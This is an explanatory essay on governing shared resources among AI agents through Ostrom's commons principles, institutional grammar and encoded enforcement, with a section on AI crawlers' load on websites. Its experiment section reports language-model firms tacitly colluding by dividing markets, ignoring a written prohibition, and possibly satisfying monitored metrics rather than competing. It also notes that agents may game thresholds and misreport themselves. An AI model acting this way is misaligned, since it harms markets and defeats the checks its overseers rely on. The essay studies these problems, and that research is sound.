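# Governing shared resources among AI agents: commons design principles and polycentric institutions

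## Common-pool resources and Ostrom's eight design principles

Commons governance is the study of how people who depend on a shared resource, such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal, keep it from running down. Its best-known figure is the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had kept such resources productive for generations with others that had failed. She found that the successful communities shared eight features, which she called design principles.

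Researchers have begun to ask whether the same principles could govern populations of AI agents. An agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and takes actions with little step-by-step direction. Agents share processor time, network bandwidth, radio spectrum and the servers behind public websites. When many agents use one of these resources at once, each leaves less for the rest, as happens with herders and fishers. The communities Ostrom studied solved this problem with institutions, meaning the rules, norms and shared strategies that structure repeated dealings among a set of actors. To judge whether rules that villagers worked out for themselves can also work among programs, we need to know what the principles require and how good the evidence for them is.

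### Four kinds of goods

It is hard to exclude users from a common-pool resource, and each unit one user takes is unavailable to the others. Economists call the second property subtractability. Taking units from the resource is called appropriation, and contributing what maintains it, such as labour on a canal, is called provision. Goods can be sorted into four kinds by whether exclusion is hard or easy and whether subtractability is high or low, though both properties are matters of degree.

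| | One user's take leaves less for others | One user's take leaves others as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude users** | Common-pool resource: an unlicensed radio band on which many devices transmit | Public good: a published communication protocol that any agent may follow |
| **Easy to exclude users** | Private good: a processor that one firm rents for its own agent | Club good, or toll good: a subscription database that agents open with a paid key |

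A digital resource can fall into two categories at once. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying a dataset does not diminish it. But hosting it, documenting it and defending its licence use up labour and money that somebody has to supply. Similarly, a thousand agents can read the same public web page without using it up, but their requests compete for server capacity. Technology can also move a resource from one category to another. A login wall, for example, makes an open site much closer to a club good.

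### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's objection

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a hypothetical pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin set at nearly +1. The animal also damages the pasture, a loss of about 1, but all *n* herders share that loss, so the one who added the animal bears only 1/*n* of it. His net gain is about 1 − 1/*n*, which is positive whenever there is more than one herder. Every herder therefore has a reason to keep adding animals, and they all do.

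If an extra animal earns its owner 1 and does damage *L*, shared equally among *n* herders, the group breaks even when *L* is exactly 1. When *L* is greater than 1 but less than *n*, each herder gains by adding an animal, but the group loses. With 100 herders and *L* = 5, a herder who adds an animal gains 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, while the group as a whole loses 4. If all 100 add one, each gains 1 and bears 5 in damage, so each ends up 4 worse off than if nobody had. A herder who holds back alone just gives up the 0.95. The same arithmetic applies to a firm whose program sends one more request to an overloaded free service.

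Hardin listed several ways to prevent overuse, though he considered all of them objectionable. A resource could be sold, or it could stay public with entry rationed by auction, merit, lottery or queue. For pollution, where people put something into a commons that nobody can fence, he proposed laws and taxes. The only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of those affected. Many later scholars and officials reduced his proposals to a choice between private ownership and government control.

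Ostrom objected that Hardin had treated open access, where a resource has no rules or membership, as if it were shared ownership in general. Many real pastures, fisheries and canals belong to a bounded group that sets limits on its own members. Her colleague Edella Schlager coded records of 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had rules about who could fish where and how, while 11 had no organisation at all. Hardin partly conceded the point in 1998, when he narrowed his claim to the "unmanaged commons" (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026, *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*). Ostrom also doubted the usual remedy of outside enforcement. She used a simple game to argue that an enforcer who often punishes the wrong herder can leave all the herders still overgrazing.

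Ostrom accepted that the tragedy of the commons happens. In laboratory games that she ran with colleagues, anonymous players who could not talk to one another overused a shared pool more than theory predicted, and simply letting them talk reduced the overuse. AI agents may overuse shared resources in the same way, because agents from different firms often interact as strangers with no channel for bargaining.

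### The eight principles

Ostrom first looked for rules that were associated with success. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found 27 kinds of rule about who may enter and 112 about who may take what, where and when, but no single rule worked across places. She therefore looked for features that very different sets of rules had in common. The fishers and irrigators need not have had these principles in mind. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, later gathered the field research on all eight principles, including nearly all the village cases below.

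1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In village-run inshore fisheries, keeping outsiders off the fishing grounds was the main way of limiting the catch. Corneli (2016), in *An institutional approach to computational social creativity*, suggests software counterparts: an access control list, which records who may change what, and an interface that admits only programs that follow its protocol.

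2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users get is in proportion to what they put in. Peruvian irrigators share water according to the needs of each field in normal times, but when it runs short they make sure that every household has enough to subsist on. In the Andean system of Huayncotas, farmers owe canal maintenance in proportion to the land they irrigate. Agents could likewise have quotas that shrink under heavy load without falling below a working minimum, with larger quotas for operators who supply more hardware.

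3. Most of the people whom the everyday rules affect can take part in changing them. Ostrom's term for the rules about who may do this, and how, is collective-choice rules. In the Nishikanbara irrigation district in Japan, groups of water users at the ends of the canals join in revising the daily rules. The form alone is not enough: residents of Endabeg in Tanzania all belonged to the village assembly that was to manage their grazing land, but it was ineffective and the management failed. A cloud provider that sets rate limits on its own, through its terms of service, does not meet this principle. A procedure by which agents or their operators propose and vote on those limits might.

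4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and they are users themselves or answer to the users. Two forests in Nepal both had guards. In Jylachitti the households hired and paid them; in Dhulkhel the local authorities paid, villagers did not supervise the work, and people began to take too much timber. For agents, Garrido-Merchán translates monitoring into audits of model behaviour and of compute and energy use. Ostrom's condition adds that the auditor should answer to those who share the pool, and not only to whoever owns the servers.

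5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had such a scale on paper. Only the one that applied it strictly managed its forest well. A service can do the same with a warning, then a lower rate limit, then a suspension and finally a ban.

6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. On Chilika Lake in India, where traditional fishers and newcomers had no workable way to do so, the conflict ended in 1999 with the shooting of four people. The acequias, community irrigation systems in New Mexico, still share water under agreements that local courts reached more than a century ago. Two agents that claim the same time slot would need an automatic arbiter, with appeal to a person when the stakes justify it.

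7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules. Projects in West Africa in the 1990s set out to hand resources over to rural communities, but failed in part because they overlooked the institutions already there. Agents face an extra difficulty here, since whoever owns the platform can usually overwrite any rule its users adopt.

8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small governing units sit inside larger ones. Many traditional irrigation societies branch as their canals do, with one body for each channel and another for the whole. Software has a working example in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. There, as Zhou and Ianchenko describe, contributors send changes to the maintainer of one subsystem, who passes the good ones up to Linus Torvalds. Agents on one cluster of machines could divide its capacity by local rules while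 the data centre divides power among clusters.

The last of these, nested authority, is one form of polycentric governance, in which several partly independent centres of decision take account of one another. The centres can also be equal in rank. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the concept in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many towns and agencies supplied public services side by side in what reformers saw as chaos. They argued that such centres can work as a coherent system if they compete, make contracts, cooperate, or take their conflicts to some central body. When Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied city policing in the 1970s, they found no case in which a large central department did better, across several measures, than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. Among AI agents, the centres might manage separate pools of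 compute, each with its own rules, and lend capacity to one another.

### How well the principles hold up

Cox and colleagues scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Purely theoretical studies were the least supportive, with an average of 2.33 across nine studies, while the averages for the three kinds of empirical study ranged from 3.50 to 4.04.

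Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases, noting whether management had succeeded over the long term and which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two because each contained two conditions that a community could meet separately. In the table, a case supports a condition if management succeeded with the condition present or failed with it absent. The totals differ because many case descriptions omitted some of the conditions.

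| Condition | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear user group | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| Clear resource boundary | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Users help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
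| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| Cheap dispute resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Whether monitors are accountable to the users matters more than whether there are monitors at all. Nested layers of governance have the weakest support. Most of the failed cases also had them, and they were the only principle whose association with success was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In their final list, Cox and colleagues divided monitoring differently, into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource, and Ostrom adopted that version.

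Testing conditions one at a time can mislead if they work only in combination. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases using a stricter standard of success, which excluded well-kept resources whose users were in conflict or distrusted one another. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven conditions, while unsuccessful ones had 4.3. The researchers then used qualitative comparative analysis, which applies Boolean logic to find which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. No condition was enough alone. Across resource types, the two that most clearly separated success from failure were rules that fit local circumstances and benefits in proportion to contributions.

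Other conditions depended on the resource. A clear user group mattered most for mobile resources such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for forests and for water inside a canal system. Processor time in a data centre looks more like canal water, since it is delivered through built infrastructure that somebody can meter. But the evidence for these combinations is fragile, because only 27 of the 69 cases had complete data and the results changed with the assumptions that Baggio and colleagues made about the missing data.

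The principles are patterns found in cases that survived, and neither review shows that they cause survival. Research on forest guards illustrates the problem. One study in the Indian Himalaya found that forests were in better condition where villages hired guards for more months of the year. Another, of 95 community forests in India, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already deteriorating. The principles may also have a common cause. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of mutually vulnerable people, and that this explains why they could sustain such rules. If they are right, copying the rules into a population without that vulnerability may achieve little. Cox and colleagues recommend treating the principles as probabilistic and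 leave open whether they apply beyond the scale of a community.

### How AI agents differ from villagers

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, raises a related doubt about agents. Using the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of what any lasting social system must do, Ruan listed sixteen institutions that an internet-wide society of agents should have and checked which ones Ostrom's principles address. The principles covered eight, including membership, rule-making, monitoring and courts. They did not specify how to certify agents' capabilities, govern investment, bring newcomers into the community's norms, or maintain its values. Ruan's explanation is that Ostrom could assume the members of a local community had stable shared values, which can't be assumed of agents from unrelated developers.

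A shorter checklist would have yielded fewer than eight gaps, and Ruan concedes that the mapping is an interpretive device, not a testable claim. The point about shared values is better supported, because it agrees with what Singleton and Taylor argued from the human cases.

Unlike villagers, agents can be copied. An agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does, can start a thousand copies for the price of the computing time. Any rule that grants one share or one vote per user therefore faces the Sybil problem, in which one actor poses as many to gain extra shares, votes or fresh reputations.

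Penalties that rise with each offence work only if repeat offenders can be recognised, but a new identity is almost as easy to create as a copy of an agent. According to Ruan, an attacker who uploaded 1,184 malicious add-ons to the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, would have needed only another account on the code-hosting site GitHub to return under a new name.

Agents with different names and owners often run on the same model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. A flaw in a popular model can therefore show up in thousands of agents at once, whereas fishers seldom all make the same mistake at the same time. Ruan warns that the behaviour the institutions were designed around may also shift abruptly if operators move to a new model en masse.

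A language model also keeps nothing from one session to the next unless its developers store notes and feed them back in, so an agent may meet a neighbour it cheated yesterday and have no record of it. The trust and reciprocity that Ostrom's principles are meant to sustain would need a record kept outside the agent. This need is more urgent because agents act fast enough to drain a pool long before a human council could meet. Speed also makes monitoring easier, because software can log every request for almost nothing, whereas a village has to pay a guard.

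Rules can be enforced more durably against operators than against individual agents. In 2021 the leaders of the Linux kernel project banned every contributor with a University of Minnesota address after researchers there deliberately submitted bugs, penalising the organisation and not just the accounts involved. A commons could similarly penalise an operator by banning all its agents, though Ruan notes that this kind of accountability assumes an honest operator and fails when the operator is the attacker. Holding operators accountable also does not settle whether the user in Ostrom's sense, who has a right to help make the rules, is the agent that takes the units or the operator that profits from them.

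## Writing institutional rules that machines can read and execute

Anyone who writes a rule for software has to specify whether "user" means the agent or the operator, because a program can't rely on a shared understanding of the word as villagers can. Ostrom and her colleagues developed two tools that help: a framework that lists the parts of a situation that rules can change, and a grammar for the sentences that state rules. They built both to study people, but other researchers have since turned them into data formats and running code.

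### The parts of a situation that rules can change

Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) gives a full account of the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework. The framework centres on the action situation, a setting in which participants choose among actions and jointly produce outcomes. To describe one, an analyst lists the participants, the positions they hold, the actions open to each position, the possible outcomes, how much control each participant has over those outcomes, what participants know, and the costs and benefits. The physical world, the community and the rules all shape the situation. Participants who dislike the outcomes may change their behaviour or try to change the rules.

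Suppose six firms each run an agent on the same server, which can handle 6,000 requests an hour. That limit is a physical condition, and the firms' past dealings with one another are a feature of the community. The firms can change the rules more easily than either of these inputs. Ostrom and the political scientist Sue Crawford sorted rules into seven types by the part of the situation that each directly changes.

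| Type of rule | What it settles | Example on the shared server | What holds if no such rule exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | There are agents and one administrator | Everyone has the same role |
| Boundary | Who enters or leaves a role | Only agents with a named operator may connect | Anyone may take the role |
| Choice | What the holder of a role must, must not or may do | An agent must not send more than 1,000 requests an hour | Anything physically possible |
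| Aggregation | Whose agreement a decision needs | Four of the six operators must approve a new quota | Each participant acts alone |
| Information | Who may or must tell whom what | The administrator publishes each agent's hourly count | Anyone may tell anyone anything |
| Payoff | Rewards and penalties | An operator pays a fee for each breach | Everyone keeps what they can take and defend |
| Scope | Which outcomes must or must not come about | No request may wait longer than ten seconds | Any outcome that is physically possible |

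With all seven defaults in force, the server is in what Ostrom called a Hobbesian state of nature, much like Hardin's pasture.

A rule of one type usually affects other parts of the situation too. New York has long limited the number of taxi medallions, the permits a cab needs to pick up passengers on the street. This boundary rule also raises medallion holders' earnings and can make passengers wait longer. Small details can matter just as much. In laboratory experiments by the economists Grether, Isaac and Plott, committees divided airport landing slots by unanimous vote. The results depended strongly on whether, if the members failed to agree, the old allocation stayed, slots were assigned by chance, or slots went from the largest holders to those with few or none. If the server's operators had to agree unanimously on quotas, whoever would do best in a deadlock would have the most bargaining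 power.

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern day-to-day decisions, such as how many requests an agent may send. The collective-choice rules of the third design principle determine how operational rules are made, such as by requiring four of the six operators to approve a new quota. Constitutional rules determine who may change that requirement. She compared these levels to layered computer languages, where what a program can do at one level depends on the level beneath. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which keeps expectations stable. However, the owner of a server can usually overwrite all three levels at once.

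### Rules, norms and shared strategies

In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom proposed a standard five-part form, known as ADICO, for the statements that make up an institution. An example with all five parts is "Registered agents must not send more than 1,000 requests an hour while the server is in shared use, or else the administrator slows them."

- The Attributes identify whom the statement covers, here registered agents. If a statement leaves them out, it covers every member of the group.
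- The Deontic is "must", "must not" or "may".
- The aIm is the action or outcome concerned, here sending more than 1,000 requests an hour.
- The Conditions are when and where the statement applies, here while the server is in shared use. Without them, it applies always and everywhere.
- The Or else is the penalty for a breach, here being slowed.

A statement with all five parts is a rule. Without the Or else, it becomes a norm: "Registered agents must not send more than 1,000 requests an hour while the server is in shared use." Without both the Or else and the Deontic, it becomes a shared strategy: "Registered agents send at most 1,000 requests an hour while the server is in shared use." Ostrom's example of a norm is a notice on an office microwave telling people to clean up their own mess. Her example of a shared strategy is that whoever placed a phone call rings back if the line drops.

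The three Deontics are convenient for programmers because each can define the other two. "Must register" means the same as "must not fail to register", and "may connect" means that connecting is not forbidden. But permission to use a resource does not guarantee its supply. An agent that may send 1,000 requests an hour has a right to that capacity only if someone else has a duty to provide it.

Crawford and Ostrom used the prisoner's dilemma to work out what each part adds. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets *c* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0, with 1 > *c* > *d* > 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does.

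A shared strategy changes only what the players expect of each other. Suppose they both cooperate until someone defects, and then defect in all *t* rounds that remain. Cooperating yields more than defecting if *c* + *tc* > 1 + *td*. With *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, this is true only if more than one round remains.

A norm changes the payoffs. A player who obeys it gains δ<sub>o</sub>, in pride or reputation, and one who breaks it loses δ<sub>b</sub>, in guilt or blame. Cooperating with a cooperator is now the better choice if *c* + δ<sub>o</sub> > 1 − δ<sub>b</sub>, so with *c* = 0.6 the two terms must add up to more than 0.4. A rule adds a fine, provided that somebody detects the breach and somebody imposes the fine. Experiments are needed to show whether writing "must not" in an agent's instructions creates any δ for a language model.

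### When the penalty is itself a rule

Adding "or else" to a statement makes it a rule only if the penalty is genuine, and Ostrom set three tests for that. The group must have decided on the penalty collectively. Another rule or norm must change what somebody may or must do after a breach, for instance by letting a village officer impound a cow, which would otherwise be theft. And somebody must have the job of watching for breaches. A government need not be involved. A website's warning that it may block abusive traffic fails the third test if nobody has the job of looking for such traffic.

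The penalty therefore depends on further statements, each with its own actor, Deontic and conditions. Institutional Grammar 2.0, a revision by Christopher Frantz and Saba Siddiki, makes this explicit by treating the Or else as a separate statement, linked to the first and built from the same parts (Frantz, 2025, *IG Parser*).

The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2022) also describes an added Object component, the thing or person that receives the action, so "slow" and "the agent" are coded separately. The revised grammar divides the old Conditions into activation conditions, which trigger the statement, and execution constraints, which limit how the actor carries out the action. It also adds constitutive statements, which define things instead of regulating behaviour, such as "An hourly quota is 1,000 requests from one agent in one clock hour."

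Coders can work at three levels of detail. IG Core splits a sentence into its parts. IG Extended also splits any part that contains another statement, such as the condition "if the monitor reports a breach". IG Logico adds labels for meaning, such as "sanction" for "slow" and "enforcer" for "administrator".

Now consider the instruction "an agent over its hourly quota is slowed, and suspended if it repeats". It leaves out who does the slowing, by how much and for how long, and what counts as repeating. Besides the definition of the quota, a full encoding needs a second constitutive statement: "A repeat breach is any breach within 24 hours of an earlier one by the same agent." Any other breach counts as a first breach. The operators could then adopt these five regulative statements by vote:

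| Statement | Who | Deontic | Action and object | When | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota rule | Registered agent | must not | send requests beyond its hourly quota | in any hour | the slowing rule or the suspension rule applies |
| Slowing rule | Administrator | must | limit the agent to 100 requests an hour for three hours | when the monitor reports a first breach | the replacement norm applies |
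| Suspension rule | Administrator | must | disconnect the agent for 24 hours | when the monitor reports a repeat breach | the replacement norm applies |
| Monitoring rule | Monitor | must | report every breach to the administrator | at the end of each hour | the replacement norm applies |
| Replacement norm | Operators | must | replace the administrator or monitor | when an audit finds that either neglected a duty | none |

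The chain of penalties has to end somewhere, and here it ends in a norm, because nobody penalises operators who fail to replace a negligent administrator. Ostrom allows either a rule or a norm to back a penalty, but the whole structure then depends on the operators' willingness to act. The encoding also reveals a gap in the definition of a repeat breach, which should probably count breaches by operator rather than by agent because of the Sybil problem.

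A programmer might prefer that the server refuse the 1,001st request. Under Ostrom's grammar, that would not be a rule for the agent, because a rule must be physically possible both to follow and to break. A hard limit is one of the physical inputs to the situation, like the size of the processor. It needs no penalties, but it also prevents an agent from exceeding the quota in an emergency and answering for it afterwards.

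### From records to running code

Social scientists first used such records to build simulations. MAIA (Modelling Agent systems based on Institutional Analysis) is a framework for researchers who understand a community but have little programming experience. *An analysis and design framework for agent-based social simulation* (Ghorbani, Dignum and Dijkema, 2011) described an early version with two layers. In the first, the modeller breaks a social system down into physical, collective and constitutional structures, and in the second, adds enough detail to program them. According to their summary *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation for the Social Scientist*, the same three researchers aimed to add a logical version of the institutional grammar, along with rules for generating code automatically. *Model-driven agent-based simulation* (Bots, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2014) then specified MAIA's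 procedural semantics, which define step by step what a computer should do with each part of a model.

IG Parser does a narrower job. A person marks up a sentence by hand, and the software checks the markup and turns it into a table or a tree diagram. In its notation, the quota rule and its two penalties look like this:

```
A(agent) D(must not) I(send) Bdir(requests) Cex(beyond its hourly quota)
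O{
  O{A(administrator) D(must) I(slow) Bdir(agent) Cac(after a first breach)}
  [XOR]
  O{A(administrator) D(must) I(suspend) Bdir(agent) Cac(after a repeat breach)}
}
```

Bdir marks the direct object, Cex an execution constraint and Cac an activation condition. XOR means one or the other but not both. The parser's output is meant for analysts, who can count how many duties a law places on each actor or compare two laws part by part. The parser does not enforce the rules. Fine-grained coding takes so much labour that most studies using it have covered few statements, and Frantz suggests that language models could do some of the coding.

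Other projects skip the grammar and write rules directly as programs. Examples include smart contracts that run on a blockchain, laws that agents draft in Python, and versions of Ostrom's principles written in event calculus, a logic for tracking what each event changes.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) moves from recording rules in a grammar to enforcing them live. It uses a governance graph, whose nodes are the standings an agent can have: active, warned, fined, suspended, or credited for good behaviour. The arrows are the permitted moves between standings, including ways back to good standing. The designers write each rule in the ADICO form with an added Object, and attach its "Or else" component to an arrow. For example, a firm must choose its quantities independently, or else it moves from active to warned.

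A program called the Oracle checks public data against fixed thresholds, without calling a language model, and opens a case when it finds signs of a breach. A second program, the Controller, applies the penalty only if the published graph contains the corresponding arrow, and it records every step in a log that nobody can edit. Unlike the administrator in the quota example, the Controller cannot skip a required penalty, so the records need no further rule about who penalises the enforcer.

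The design relies on deterrence. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from breaking the rule, *p* the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* the expected loss from that penalty. Breaking the rule does not pay if *pS* ≥ Δπ. If a breach earns an extra 100 and leads to a penalty one time in four, the penalty must cost at least 400. The penalty must be larger if a firm can profit for several rounds before the evidence builds up, because Δπ covers only one round.

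### A written ban against an enforced rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the governance graph in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds. They could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and market shares, and kept notes from round to round. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models in this position divide the market without being told to. Each firm specialises in one product and leaves the other to its rival, so each has a near-monopoly.

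The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no governance. In the second, their prompts included a notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing up the products and restricting supply to raise prices. The notice warned that somebody might monitor their decisions but specified no penalty, which made it a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's terms. In the third, the governance graph was in force. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could produce nothing for a fixed period. Every round, each firm also received a notice of both firms' standing and advice on how to recover its own.

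The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each with a copy of itself and with each of the other two. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs per condition, making 90 runs per condition. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became. Their baseline was the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's output is its best response to the other's.

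| Outcome | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Market concentration above baseline | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above baseline (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The written prohibition made little difference on average. Collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 in the Grok-4 Fast pairing but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 in the GPT-5 Mini pairing. Collusion fell in all six pairings with the governance graph. The graph's effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation) was 1.28 compared with no governance and 1.21 compared with the written prohibition, both large by the usual conventions. With the six pairings as the units of comparison,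 the *p*-value is 0.031, the lowest a two-sided test of this kind can produce with six pairs.

The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action, so this was not the effect of an unused threat. It suspended firms only 12 times and rejected 244 suspension requests because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

The experiment is good evidence that these models respond to the whole enforcement package, but weaker evidence that the fines caused the response. The notices that came with the governance graph told firms every round to diversify across products, which is almost exactly what the researchers measured, and no condition gave firms the same notices without the fines. The Oracle also monitored concentration and specialisation, the two measures behind the collusion grade, so firms may have learned to satisfy those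 measures rather than to compete in general. All three models were small, fast ones from 2025, and stronger models may respond differently to a written prohibition.

The experiment has two further limits as evidence about commons. The firms had no say in the rules, so it tested monitoring and graduated sanctions without collective choice. It also did not test what happens when enforcement stops. Ostrom reviews one experiment in which people cooperated under an imposed rule but, after its removal, did worse than players who had relied on talking face to face from the start.

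### What encoding leaves out

Many institutions depend on vague standards, such as "fair use" or "a reasonable share". To make such a standard executable, somebody has to replace it with a number, which agents can then aim for. In the Cournot experiment, a firm could regain good standing only if the concentration index, the sum of the two firms' squared market shares, was no higher than 0.65. A firm with 77 per cent of a product's sales could still pass, because 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds and propose testing for such loopholes.

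Numerical limits also go out of date. A quota of 1,000 requests an hour allows far more computation when a single request can start hours of processing than when each request fetches a page. People usually notice such a change and reinterpret the rule, though they may disagree about what it means. A program keeps counting requests the same way until somebody rewrites the definition.

Discretion is hard to encode for a different reason. Frantz gives the example "Officers must issue warning or fine violating drivers", which the grammar divides into two linked statements, one for the warning and one for the fine. The encoding records that the officer has a choice, but not how a good officer makes it. Ostrom observes that highway patrols tolerate some speeds above the legal limit. A programmer who encodes the posted limit therefore creates a stricter rule than the one patrols enforce. The programmer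 could add the tolerance as a second threshold, but drivers would soon treat that as the limit.

This is one case of the gap between rules-in-form, which are on paper, and rules-in-use, which people follow and enforce. Ostrom's grammar is meant for rules-in-use, so a written statement that participants don't know about, or that nobody enforces, does not count, even if it fits the ADICO form. Encoding the penalty scales of the three Maharashtra forest communities would have produced three similar records, although only one community strictly applied its scale.

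Automatic enforcement narrows this gap because the Controller can do only what the published graph allows. But the gap can reappear, for example if an administrator quietly exempts a favoured customer or if agents settle into a pattern just below the threshold. Ostrom identified rules-in-use by looking for the rules that participants would cite to justify their actions to one another. This method is less reliable with agents, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed their system assuming that agents may not report faithfully on themselves. Researchers will therefore have to infer the rules that agents really follow mainly from logs of their actions and the resulting penalties.

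## How the open web controls access by crawlers and AI agents

Since 1994, websites have published machine-readable rules for crawlers, the programs that follow links and download pages. A text file lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, but nothing happens to a crawler that fetches them anyway. This was enough while search engines mostly followed the rules and sent readers to the sites. AI companies now take far more pages for each reader they send, both to train models and to answer users' questions. Site owners have responded with stronger barriers, but these are all weakened by the fact that a website often can't tell who is requesting a page.

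### Text, servers and volunteers

On an open site such as Wikipedia, the text is a public good, but the servers and bandwidth are a common-pool resource. Requests compete for capacity, and a site that serves anyone who asks cannot easily exclude one heavy user.

The third resource is the work of the people who write and correct the text. Their time is also subtractable, since they can't write during the hours they spend undoing a bot's edits. But reading an article takes none of their time. The larger risk is a failure of provision. If fewer people visit, fewer may become contributors, and the text goes out of date.

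Scholars call shared information, together with the community and rules that maintain it, a knowledge commons. Measures that protect its servers may not protect its contributors. For example, an AI company that downloads all of Wikipedia once and answers questions from its own copy puts little load on the servers, but the company's users may never see the site.

### What bots cost the servers

The number of requests is a poor measure of load, as the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, explained in slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a technical standards body for the internet. The foundation has two main data centres and five caching centres that hold copies of pages. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, so a cache can often answer their requests. Crawlers visit any address they find, including pages that hardly anyone reads, so their requests are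 more likely to reach the main data centres.

Bots accounted for 65 per cent of the Wikimedia Foundation's most expensive traffic, according to foundation figures published in April 2025 in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper (The Signpost, 2025). Demand for bandwidth to serve images and other media had grown steadily since early 2024, largely because programs were collecting openly licensed pictures for AI models. The 65 per cent covers all bots, so it does not show how much of the cost came from AI companies.

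The same problem affects figures for the whole web. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) compares two of them. The security firm Imperva found that automated programs made more than 53 per cent of all requests to its customers in 2025. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for more than a fifth of the web, counted only requests for web pages and found that 57.5 per cent were automated in June 2026. Neither figure separates AI from other automation. The data company 51Degrees put AI bots alone at 13 per cent of web traffic (Benjamin, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, 2026).

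Fetches triggered by a user's question are still a minority of AI traffic, but *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that they increased more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025.

In May 2026 the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search the database of facts behind Wikipedia, partly failed for almost four days. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) summarises Wikimedia's incident report. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old. Engineers based their first rate limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests, but the sample missed one of the scrapers responsible. Someone found that scraper on the last day by reading the logs by hand. The limits also restricted legitimate users.

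Wikimedia announced in October that OpenAI's agents had made millions of requests to its sites and may have contributed to the outage, as Greig reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). The incident report attributes the outage to aggressive scrapers but doesn't identify a company, so the link remains unproven. The service was already fragile because it runs on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018. Better infrastructure would have reduced the damage, but a nonprofit has to pay for it out of donations.

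### Fewer readers, and perhaps fewer contributors

Cloudflare publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor it sends to a site. In June 2025 Anthropic's ratio was about 70,900 to one. By July 2026 it had fallen below 2,000, while OpenAI's was in the high hundreds and Google's was about five. The ratio overstates the imbalance when visits from a company's app don't record where they came from. Chowdhury points out that Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking crawlers. Crawling for training never produces a visit, so a high ratio does not show that a site has lost readers.

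Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated that loss more directly. Google began showing AI-written summaries above search results to all US users in May 2024, but not by default in the European Union until 2025. The researchers therefore compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and repeated the comparison in French.

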